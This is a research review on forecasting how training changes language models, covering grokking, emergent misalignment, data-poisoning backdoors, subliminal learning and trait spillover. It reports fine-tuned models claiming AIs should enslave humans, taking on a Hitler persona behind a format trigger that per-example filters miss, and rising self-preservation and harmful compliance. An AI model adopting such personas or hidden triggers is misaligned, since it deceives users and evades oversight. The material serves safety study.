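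Semi-grokking is a late rise to middling test accuracy, which should occur near the critical dataset size if a mixture is most efficient. The researchers ran 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one of them reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The six runs show that semi-grokking is possible, but the prediction that it would occur was the weakest of the predictions, since the account was also compatible with finding no such runs.

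These successes are impressive because they were not obvious without the account, but most of them belong to the lower grades of partial prediction. Varma and colleagues predicted the direction of a change and the existence of a threshold, but they had to find the threshold by experiment, and it wasn't a single number. Networks trained from scratch semi-grokked to about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. They call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" and leave open why generalising circuits develop slowly and why the delay grows so quickly as data become scarce.

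### Grokking without weight decay

An account that relies on weight decay does not explain Power and colleagues' run on division, which used none. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency to favour efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why networks usually take longer to grok with less weight decay, but nobody has measured this tendency in a way that allows a forecast.

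Networks that failed to grok without weight decay in two studies might have done so with more training. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, meaning pressures such as weight decay that favour simpler solutions. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with a standard optimiser to add modulo 31 never grokked without weight decay, while all the networks that had weight decay and fitted the training set did. These results seem to show that weight decay is necessary, but the runs lasted only 40,000 and 15,000 epochs respectively, compared with a million steps in the study on division.

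Other results are harder to reconcile with the account. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay while its norm was rising. If a move to a solution with a smaller norm caused all grokking, the norm should have fallen. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which delayed generalisation occurs without weight decay. In that model, regularisation changes how long the delay lasts and can keep test accuracy from reaching a given level. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, so it is not specific to neural networks.

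*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a different reason why weight decay helps. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't change any answer. The scores can grow so large that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic stop the network from learning. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by preventing this growth and the resulting errors. Both explanations predict that some weight decay will promote grokking, so confirming that prediction doesn't favour either one. Ungrokking is better evidence for the efficiency account, because arithmetic errors alone don't explain why a network would lose a rule when trained on fewer examples.

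Even the direction of weight decay's effect holds only within a range of strengths. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of about 12,000 weights to add modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0, where the penalty was strong enough to prevent learning. A developer who knew only that weight decay helps would have been right to increase it to 0.1 but wrong to increase it to 1.0.

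### Forecasting when a network will grok

Training loss and accuracy look much the same whether a network is about to grok or never will. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a subtler sign by measuring how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps, across many learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The settings with strong oscillations were broadly those in which the network generalised within 10,000 steps. This method could save researchers a lot of computing time, but it only roughly indicates whether a network will grok, doesn't predict when, and has no stated error rate. Large learning rates also increased oscillations without reliably leading to grokking.

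*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that the curvature of the loss around the path of training rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Blocking the part of each update that pointed away from that path prevented grokking, but raising the curvature did not make it happen sooner. The curvature may therefore be a useful warning of grokking without being its cause.

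*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a stricter standard for what counts as a forecast. Howe scored each method on how early it gave a warning and how often it gave a false alarm in runs where the ability never appeared. On new seeds of a familiar type of run, the best method warned a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay. But it largely stopped working on runs in which Howe deliberately held the weight norm at unusual values. The intervention disrupted the measurements that had suppressed false alarms in ordinary runs. Another method at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on fresh runs.

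Howe's clearest success was with small language models. Many transformers acquire induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the latest token is "A", they predict "B". Induction heads depend on an earlier component that passes on information about the previous token. In 30 runs that differed only in their seed, this component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability to copy repeated sequences, and the order in which runs acquired it predicted almost exactly the order in which they learned to copy. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

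Howe also designed an artificial language in which the earlier component was useful for something else. When he then made the copying ability impossible to learn, the warning was false in all 10 runs. The false alarms disappeared when the warning also required an early rise in copying behaviour. The forecast therefore depended on knowing which components the ability needs and what else they might be useful for.

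### Whether large language models grok

Researchers usually demonstrate grokking by training a network on a small dataset, repeated thousands of times. In pretraining, language models are trained on far more data with much less repetition, so they rarely go through a long period of fitting all their training data but failing on new examples. Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks now do.

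Some abilities nevertheless appear suddenly in language models. Howe examined saved checkpoints from several public model families. In five sets of Pythia models, the copying ability was almost absent after about 1 billion tokens of training and strong at the next checkpoint, after about 2 billion. OLMo-2 already had the earlier component after 1 billion tokens but could not yet copy. As in grokking, an internal change came before a visible one, but this is not grokking in the strict sense because the models were still far from fitting their training text.

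Fewer studies have looked for grokking directly in language models. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained transformers on addition and subtraction for much longer than they needed to fit the data. Accuracy on familiar problems levelled off near 98%, while accuracy on a withheld combination of 5 and 7 stayed at 0%. The paper suggests that a large network may remain stuck in a memorised solution. Alternatively, withholding only one combination may have put too little pressure on the network to learn the intended rule. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examines how to monitor a shift from memorising to generalising without a test set.

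In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules. They also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, and they trace much of grokking to a mismatch between the weight norms that give low training loss and those that give low test loss. Many networks therefore seem able to grok under particular conditions, but grokking doesn't seem to be the normal course of training.

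### Could an inner optimiser appear late and suddenly?

An essay called *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* proposes that an inner optimiser could arise in the same way. Imagine an RL agent that has memorised good actions for a complicated environment. A general planning circuit might give the same actions in some situations. Regularisation would favour handing those situations over to the planner once

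complexity of memorised actions > complexity of planner + complexity of the rule for when to use it

As the planner improved, it could take over in more situations. The agent's reward would hardly change, since its actions in training were already good, but its behaviour in new situations would now depend on the planner's objective.

The argument closely resembles the one about circuit efficiency. A planner needs a roughly fixed amount of a network's capacity, while memorised actions need more as the number of situations grows, so beyond some number of situations the planner should be more efficient. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 toy model already implied that a variety of situations favours search. The essay adds the suggestion that the change to planning could come after performance had apparently settled.

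The essay's scenario needs conditions that may not hold in large models. A commenter on the essay objects that grokking set-ups differ materially from language-model training, so they don't supply a mechanism for it. The commenter takes them as a hint that, more generally, simple solutions can be hard to reach because many parts of the network have to line up.

Varma and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. Their explanation of the sudden jump assumes no useful circuits lie between the memorising and generalising ones. A realistic task allows many, which need weights of different sizes and develop at different speeds. An agent might learn a few heuristics, then better ones, then some limited planning, and its test results would improve gradually. Planning also takes computing time, which weight decay doesn't penalise.

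The essay responds to the first objection by citing a speculation by Nanda and Tom Lieberum that large models grok many small things all the time, and that their loss curves look smooth because the separate jumps average out. Induction heads make this more plausible. But gradual improvements would also add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth curve isn't evidence either way.

No one has yet shown an inner optimiser arising through grokking. In the Sokoban agents, behaviour changed at about the time that internal plans appeared, so the internal change was not hidden. The clock algorithm gives the intended answer to every addition problem, so grokking is no evidence that a circuit that appears late will have the wrong objective. Evidence for that claim still has to come from cases such as the CoinRun agents.

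### Checking a model midway through training

After 100,000 steps, the division network fitted its training data and could do almost nothing else. A developer who tested it then could reasonably have predicted, wrongly, that further training would change little. Test results at a checkpoint are good evidence about that checkpoint but weaker evidence about the finished model, especially if the rest of the run will repeat a small dataset many times. Fine-tuning and RL on a limited set of tasks resemble that situation more than pretraining does, although researchers have not yet established how often grokking occurs in them.

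Ungrokking is a reason to repeat tests when the training data change. A model may pass a test because it has learned a general rule, then lose the rule during later training on a narrow subset of the data. Its training accuracy would stay perfect, so only held-out examples would reveal the loss. For arithmetic networks, the efficiency account predicts that the risk is greatest when the subset is small. Extending this prediction to a language model's honesty, for example, would be a guess, because nobody has identified two competing circuits there and measured their efficiency.

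Internal measures can give earlier warnings if someone knows what to measure. In Howe's small models, the first sign came at about 84% of the time needed for the ability to appear, even when the learning rate changed. If the first sign came at step 10,000, the ability would be expected at about step 11,900, with an uncertainty range of about 11,100 to 13,600. A developer who checked only every 10,000 steps could miss the whole interval between the sign and the ability. To use the warning, the developer would need to check much more often and to have studied the ability in earlier runs. For an ability or propensity that no one has studied this way, a flat test curve midway through training doesn't rule out a sudden change later.

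## Fine-tuning results that few people predicted

Researchers could predict ungrokking because they already had an account of what happens inside small arithmetic networks. They had no such account for the fine-tuning of large language models, and between 2023 and 2026 several experiments gave results whose direction most researchers had not expected. Some of these results may have been unpredictable, because nothing known at the time pointed to them. For others, the evidence existed but nobody had put it together. A developer can reduce surprises of that kind by thinking harder before a training run. The experiments don't show how often predictions fail, since surprising results get far more attention than expected ones.

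### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on made-up facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third set gave its facts in both orders, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed.

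When the description had come first in training, the largest model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where the right name was no more probable than a random one. Yet a model given "A is B" in its prompt easily infers that B is A, so the failure lies in what training stores.

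GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33%. This is weaker evidence because outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

Few people predicted the reversal curse, but it was probably predictable. Researchers who edited facts inside language models had already found that their edits didn't carry over to the reverse direction. The training method also gave a reason to expect it, since a gradient step on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but nothing in the loss rewards predicting A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the failure partly to the training objective. If this explanation is right, training on reversed text should help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models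 on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for help with code. The example answers contained security vulnerabilities that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that one such model, when asked for three philosophical thoughts, replied that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. The Financial Times' *How AI models can optimise for malice* reports that about one in five answers to open-ended questions were villainous.

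That share is only a rough guide. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers re-scored the same outputs with a different judge or threshold.

Owain Evans, who took part in the study, describes its controls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the researchers removed the vulnerabilities from the code, the misalignment disappeared. In another control, they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for vulnerabilities to use in a computer security class, and the misalignment mostly disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which depends on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

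Weaker models showed much less misalignment on this dataset, perhaps because they don't recognise why the answers are harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on later results, Evans reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 and also appeared in models not yet trained on human preferences. The effect is therefore not just a flaw in preference training.

### What people expected

The researchers surveyed a small group of people, describing the experiment without revealing the outcome, and the respondents did not expect the result. Evans did not give 80,000 Hours a sample size, so the survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole. He knew of no earlier theoretical argument for the effect. The researchers found it by accident, according to *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*.

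Researchers already knew that fine-tuning, even on harmless examples, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who relied on this would have predicted the wrong failure for the insecure-code model. It still refused to give a recipe for napalm, but it volunteered violent ideas to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

A better starting point was the idea, around since 2022, that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters and that the assistant is one of them. Suppose that fine-tuning works like an inference about which character is speaking. At the start, a helpful assistant has nearly all the probability, a broadly malicious character has 1 in 1,000, and a character that is malicious only when writing code has 1 in 10,000. A helpful assistant would hardly ever add a vulnerability without being asked, so enough examples of this rule it out. The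 two malicious characters fit the examples equally well, so the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1, and the broadly malicious one ends up with 91% of the probability. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful assistant would also supply it, so the probabilities barely change.

This is Evans's own explanation with invented numbers. It gives the right direction for both the main result and the control, but not the size, because nobody has measured the starting probabilities. A forecaster could also reasonably have expected the model to write bad code and otherwise stay unchanged, since neural networks can learn very specific habits, as Evans acknowledges. The literature of the time contained an argument for the right answer, but no good way to choose between the two arguments.

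### Testing the persona explanation

If fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character the model already represents, researchers should be able to find that character inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable content. The feature that most effectively pushed the original model towards misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

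*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in previously well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought their rates back to near normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results show that such features can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning always works through them.

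Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. We wouldn't expect this difference if fine-tuning simply switched the model from a good character to an evil one. Part of the reason may be that some prompts leave little room for malice. A model can give ruinous financial advice that sounds sensible, but it is hard to write a malicious summary of a mathematical passage that still makes sense.

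The same experiments support the persona explanation in another way. Training on good examples from almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero. The essay *Emergent Misalignment as Contextual Role Inference* argues that such quick recovery is a sign that the model is switching roles, because repairing damaged weights should take more training.

Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal except that those with fish or seafood included a poisonous ingredient. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. The harmful advice was confined to questions about the sea, which few safety tests would cover. Someone who knew that most of the data was good might have predicted a mild effect everywhere instead.

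### How predictable the spread has become

Later work suggests that the spread of misalignment is fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

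where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so on 31% of questions about home repairs. At 84% on medical questions, the figure for home repairs would be 54%.

The researchers then predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the others. The median R², the share of variation the predictions account for, was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. Individual models could differ a lot from the common line. In one pair of subjects, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and 0.39–0.66 for the other four models.

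To use the line for prediction, a developer needs earlier experiments on the same pair of subjects and the rate in the trained subject, which can be measured only after fine-tuning. The line therefore couldn't have predicted the insecure-code result, but it does show that the size of the effect was not random. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This is closer to a forecast made in advance, and researchers have since developed several methods for making one.

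### Ninety harmless facts

In December 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues published further examples of what they call weird generalisation. To test whether a model could become misaligned without any bad behaviour in its training data, they wrote questions and answers from 90 facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, such as his liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, and none was about politics. After fine-tuning, the model said its name was Adolf Hitler, gave his mother's name as its own mother's, and answered political questions with his views. A variation with about 70 facts also worked.

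The researchers also mixed the facts, in a slightly different format, into ordinary training material, so that they made up 3% of the dataset. The model then took on the Hitler persona only when a question used that format, and otherwise behaved normally. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. A filter that checked each example separately would have found nothing objectionable.

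This result surprised its discoverers less, because the persona explanation had led them to the new effect. They designed the experiment around the idea that fine-tuning changes the assistant's character. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that they had adjusted the set-up to get it to work, so the result shows that the effect is possible but is weak evidence of how often a forecast of this kind would succeed.

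The researchers found another example by accident. They had fine-tuned a model on about 200 requests for the name of a bird, each answered with a name common in the 19th century but not today. The model began to behave as though it lived in that century, citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing old-fashioned views about women. The persona explanation covers this too, because a 19th-century writer is more likely to use old bird names. It doesn't explain why the same data had this effect in some models but not others, which the researchers are still trying to work out.

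### Owls in the numbers

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, seems to give forecasters even less evidence to work from. In the standard experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue thousands of short sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student starts from the same original model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. According to 80,000 Hours, the fine-tuned student preferred owls about 60% of the time.

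The numbers didn't transmit the preference from a GPT model to a Llama model. If they had carried some hidden association with owls, a Llama model should have picked it up, since companies train their models on similar text. Later studies, including *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), did find weak transfer between different models.

A toy network shows why a shared start matters. Suppose its number output is w₁ + w₂ and its liking for owls depends only on w₁. Raising w₁ by 1 produces a teacher that likes owls and raises its number output by 1. A student with the original weights is then trained to match that output. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, because they affect the output equally, and stops when each has risen by 0.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls from numbers alone. In a network whose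 number output depended on two other weights, the same training would leave w₁ unchanged.

The argument holds more generally for small changes. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the original ones, and let J contain the slopes of the number outputs with respect to each weight. If the student starts from the original weights and minimises half the squared error, its first step is ηJᵀJδ. The product of this step with δ is

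η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. The student never starts by moving away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the training data.

Anyone could have done this calculation before 2025, so people could have predicted the direction of the effect but didn't. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, which fits an explanation that doesn't depend on language. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found it in models that also process images. But the calculation covers teachers whose weights have changed, while the owl-loving teacher has only an extra instruction. The calculation also doesn't determine which traits will transfer or how strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer with such instructions in only one of four models, and none for a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

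Feng and colleagues then tested whether restricting the student's changes would limit the transfer. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that lets each weight matrix change in only a few directions. After training on about 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, an unrestricted student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while the most tightly restricted student did so 87% of the time. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as did training on more sequences, provided they were new and not repeats.

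Smaller changes had more side effects, the opposite of what a developer might have expected. The researchers suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be simpler than learning the sequences in some other way. This resembles the account of grokking in which weight decay favours a general rule over memorised answers. If the researchers' explanation is right, the restriction that gives the most transfer should depend on how complex the preference is, but Feng and colleagues have only preliminary results on this.

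Misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to a student model. Askin and colleagues had students write their own answers while a misaligned teacher only scored how likely each piece of text was. The students still became misaligned, and more strongly than students trained on the teacher's answers, the usual method. The teacher largely determined which tasks and topics were affected, and the data determined how much misalignment transferred. Inspecting the training text would therefore be a poor way to predict what the student will learn.

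### Warnings that models ignore

In negation neglect, a model learns a claim from documents that explicitly deny it. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) describes experiments with six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the Olympics. After fine-tuning on documents that stated a claim and warned that it was false, models showed belief in it 88.6% of the time on average. Repeating the warning or labelling the document as fiction did not remove the belief. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, reduced the rate to 39.9%.

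Earlier results gave conflicting guidance here. The reversal curse suggests looking at what the loss rewards. Every sentence that describes Sheeran's victory trains the model to predict that victory, and a warning at the top is just more text to predict. On that reasoning, the model should learn the claim. The insecure-code control suggests the opposite, because a few words saying the code was for a security class changed what the model learned from the same code.

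One possible reason for the difference is that the request for insecure code explains why a helpful assistant would write it, so the model can fit the data without changing the assistant's character. A warning gives no such alternative explanation for a detailed account of a race. In a small follow-up, gabeorosan, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, found that plain denials had little effect on models' belief in the claims, but belief was significantly lower when the text named a well-known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who rejected them. The suggested explanation is that these framings are closer to the pretraining data. If so, a developer should be able to rank new warnings by likely effectiveness before fine-tuning, based on how often similar ones accompany false statements in ordinary text.

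## Methods for forecasting how fine-tuning changes behaviour

After several fine-tuning experiments produced surprising side effects, researchers looked for forecasting methods that would work on any dataset and take less compute than the training run. Some methods extrapolate from other fine-tuning runs, some measure how a dataset affects the original model's activations, and some prompt a language model to predict the side effects. The best methods rank likely side effects fairly well, but none reliably forecasts their size.

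### Measuring spillover among 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested many forecasting methods on the same set of experiments. They strengthened one of 24 traits at a time, such as cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking or readiness to claim sentience, and measured the spillover, which is how far each of the other 23 moved. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

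They had four ways of eliciting a trait:

- They asked for it in a system prompt, which holds standing instructions for a whole conversation.
- They put eight example answers in the prompt.
- They fine-tuned the model on 50 example answers.
- They used RL, with a score for the trait as the reward.

The researchers did 240 runs, though not every model got every treatment. They excluded the 24 runs in which the intended trait barely changed.

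Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, gave each answer a score s from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. The researchers converted the scores before comparing them:

level of trait B = average over test questions of logit((s + 0.5) / 101) / σ

spillover from A to B = level of B after eliciting A − level of B before

Here σ is the standard deviation of the converted scores for B, so a spillover of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts about twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60. This weighting makes sense for a harmful behaviour that starts out rare.

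In a typical run, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the one the researchers were trying to change. Runs that changed the target trait more also tended to change the others more.

### How well each forecast ranked the side effects

Hunter and colleagues judged each forecast by its Spearman correlation with the spillover they measured. This rank correlation is 1 if the forecast puts all the trait pairs in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. It ignores errors in size. For supervised fine-tuning, the results were:

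| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | Fine-tuning runs on other models |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 | No training |
| Drift (average effect of training on other traits) | 0.58 | Many fine-tuning runs on the same model |
| RL for the same trait | 0.42 | An RL run on the same model |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 at best | A description of the experiment |
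| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | A few fine-tuning runs |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | Published psychology |
| The model's own prediction | about 0.24 | A description of the experiment |
| Spillover in the reverse direction, from B to A | 0.18 | A fine-tuning run for every trait |

The best guide to how fine-tuning would change a model was how the same fine-tuning changed other models. Nemotron is about 13 times the size of the other two models, so a developer might be able to try out a dataset on a small model first, as developers already do with pretraining data. However, all three models learned from the same 50 examples of each trait, so the result suggests only that a given dataset has similar side effects in different models. Another set of examples of the same trait might have different side effects.

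Using a system prompt to predict the effects of fine-tuning takes much less compute, since it needs no training. Putting examples in the prompt also takes little compute but is less dependable, with a correlation of 0.67 for the base model and only 0.16 for Qwen3.5-9B itself.

Side effects also depend on the training method. The best predictor of RL's side effects on one model was its side effects on the other models, with a correlation of 0.63. Rewarding cooperation may therefore have different side effects from fine-tuning a model on cooperative answers.

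Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, had access to the trait definitions and test questions but not to any results. Hunter and colleagues gave it ten different sets of instructions, most of which told it to assume a particular theory of generalisation. The correlations between its forecasts and the results ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. It did about as well with no theory as with the best one. It also made the same forecasts for all three models, so it couldn't have predicted any differences between them.

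The forecast from human psychology assumes that traits that go together in people also go together in models. It was accurate in some cases. Training on honest and humble answers lowered narcissism by 0.59, close to the forecast of 0.60. But training on narcissistic answers lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08, when the forecast was again 0.60. The forecast is the same in both directions because it uses the correlation between two human traits, but the effect of training one trait on the other often depends on which one is trained.

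Spillover from RL was much closer to symmetric. The reverse direction predicted it with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. A short calculation suggests one reason. Let a and b be the model's average scores on traits A and B, as functions of its weights. A step of RL that rewards A changes the weights by η∇a, where ∇a is the gradient of a. The effect on b is therefore about

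η ∇a · ∇b

In a single reinforcement learning (RL) step with an exact gradient, rewarding trait B changes trait A as much as rewarding A would change B. Real RL takes many steps using noisy estimates, so this symmetry would be only approximate. Supervised fine-tuning follows the gradient of the log-probability of the example answers, which depends on their wording, length and tone as well as on the trait, so the two effects need not match.

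The breeder's formula for correlated responses is also symmetric, meaning that selecting on one trait changes a second trait as much as selecting on the second changes the first, if both are measured in standard deviations and selected equally hard. In this respect, RL resembles selective breeding more than supervised fine-tuning does.

### Drift does as well as a system prompt

Drift is the change in a model's propensities that fine-tuning causes regardless of which trait it targets. To forecast how training on trait A would change trait B, Hunter and colleagues averaged the change in B across the runs that targeted other traits. This forecast uses no information about A, yet it did as well as one based on a system prompt that asked for A. The comparison is imperfect because the system-prompt result covers two models and the drift result covers three. Even so, much of the apparent side effect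 of training on a particular trait seems to come from this kind of training in general.

Drift can help a developer decide which propensities to test after fine-tuning, but it is almost useless for choosing between datasets. Suppose that training on any trait raises claims of sentience by 1 and lowers care for the user by 1. A forecast of those two changes would be right for every dataset and would give no reason to prefer one to another. Drift may also explain part of the other correlations in the table, since two models' results can be similar partly because the models drift in the same way. To measure how well a method distinguishes between datasets, one would have to subtract the drift and then test how well the method ranks the remaining changes.

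Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, its drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and Qwen3.5-9B before this training. A general pull towards the middle of the scale could explain part of that, but the correlation was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues allowed for it. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that the developer's training added. If so, anyone with access to the base model could roughly forecast the drift by testing both models, without training either. They checked this for only one model.

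They also fine-tuned each model on three datasets meant to elicit no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this raised claims of sentience by 0.15, compared with an average of 0.72 when the training targeted other traits. It lowered care for the user by 0.34, compared with 0.99. The neutral data moved both traits in the same direction but much less, so fine-tuning itself can't account for all of the drift.

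Some of the drift may depend on which model wrote the training answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on answers that three other models had written without special instructions. When Qwen3-8B had written the answers, Llama's propensities shifted towards Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90 across traits. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38, no better than chance, for a Nemotron model.

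### Harmless traits with harmful side effects

In all three models, training for several apparently harmless traits also increased harmful ones. Training models to claim sentience had the largest effect, raising self-preservation by 1.10 on average. Training on cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training on rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and training on virtue ethics, which judges actions by a person's character, raised spitefulness by 0.56.

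Drift accounts for part of this. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56 on average in Qwen3.5-9B, whatever trait the researchers were training, so training for cooperation may have added only a little to that model's compliance. The increase in punitiveness is harder to explain by drift, and psychology had predicted a decrease. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model will still refuse harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, and has to test it again.

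The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination with only one random seed, and they picked out the most striking effects from hundreds of trait pairs, where some large values will occur by chance. Agreement among the three models makes chance less likely, but an oddity in the 50 cooperative answers would have affected all three. Example answers also never show just one trait. A cooperative answer may be unusually compliant too, and the experiment can't separate the effects of cooperation and compliance.

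Nearly all the scores came from one judge. When Claude Haiku 5.5 re-scored 1,200 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, but as low as 0.69 for some traits. The researchers compared the scores with human ratings only in spot checks.

### Scoring a dataset with persona vectors

Even a perfect record of spillover between 24 traits would not cover a new dataset that mixes several of them, so a developer needs a method that takes the dataset itself as input. One such method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find the vector for flattery, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions to flatter and not to flatter, averaged the activations over each set of answers, and took the difference between the two averages.

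To score a dataset before training, they compared its answers with those the original model would give to the same prompts:

score = average of (activations on the dataset's answer − activations on the model's own answer) · v

where v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose that the dataset's answers average 3 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 1. The score is then 2, and the developer should expect fine-tuning to make the model more flattering. If the model's own answers also averaged 3, the score would be 0. The dataset would be just as flattering, but it would contain no more flattery than the model already produces.

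Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion weights on datasets with different amounts of malicious, flattering or invented content, and on others with mistakes in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. A dataset's score correlated strongly with how much of the trait each model showed after fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned on samples from real conversations, and high-scoring samples produced more of the trait than random ones.

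This score is a better basis for choosing between datasets than drift, because it differs from one dataset to the next. But many of the test datasets strongly exhibited a trait, which makes them easier to rank than two ordinary datasets that differ slightly. The developer must also choose the traits in advance. Generating the model's own answers to every prompt adds to the compute needed for a large dataset.

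The vectors seem fairly stable during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B still changed the finished assistant's behaviour when researchers added them to its activations. This makes it more plausible that a vector found before fine-tuning will mean the same thing afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues' forecast from activations on the test questions did not need persona vectors. They measured the activations along 150 randomly chosen directions and fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that gives most of its inputs zero weight. Fitting the regression requires results from already fine-tuned models.

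### Simulating a dataset's effect without training

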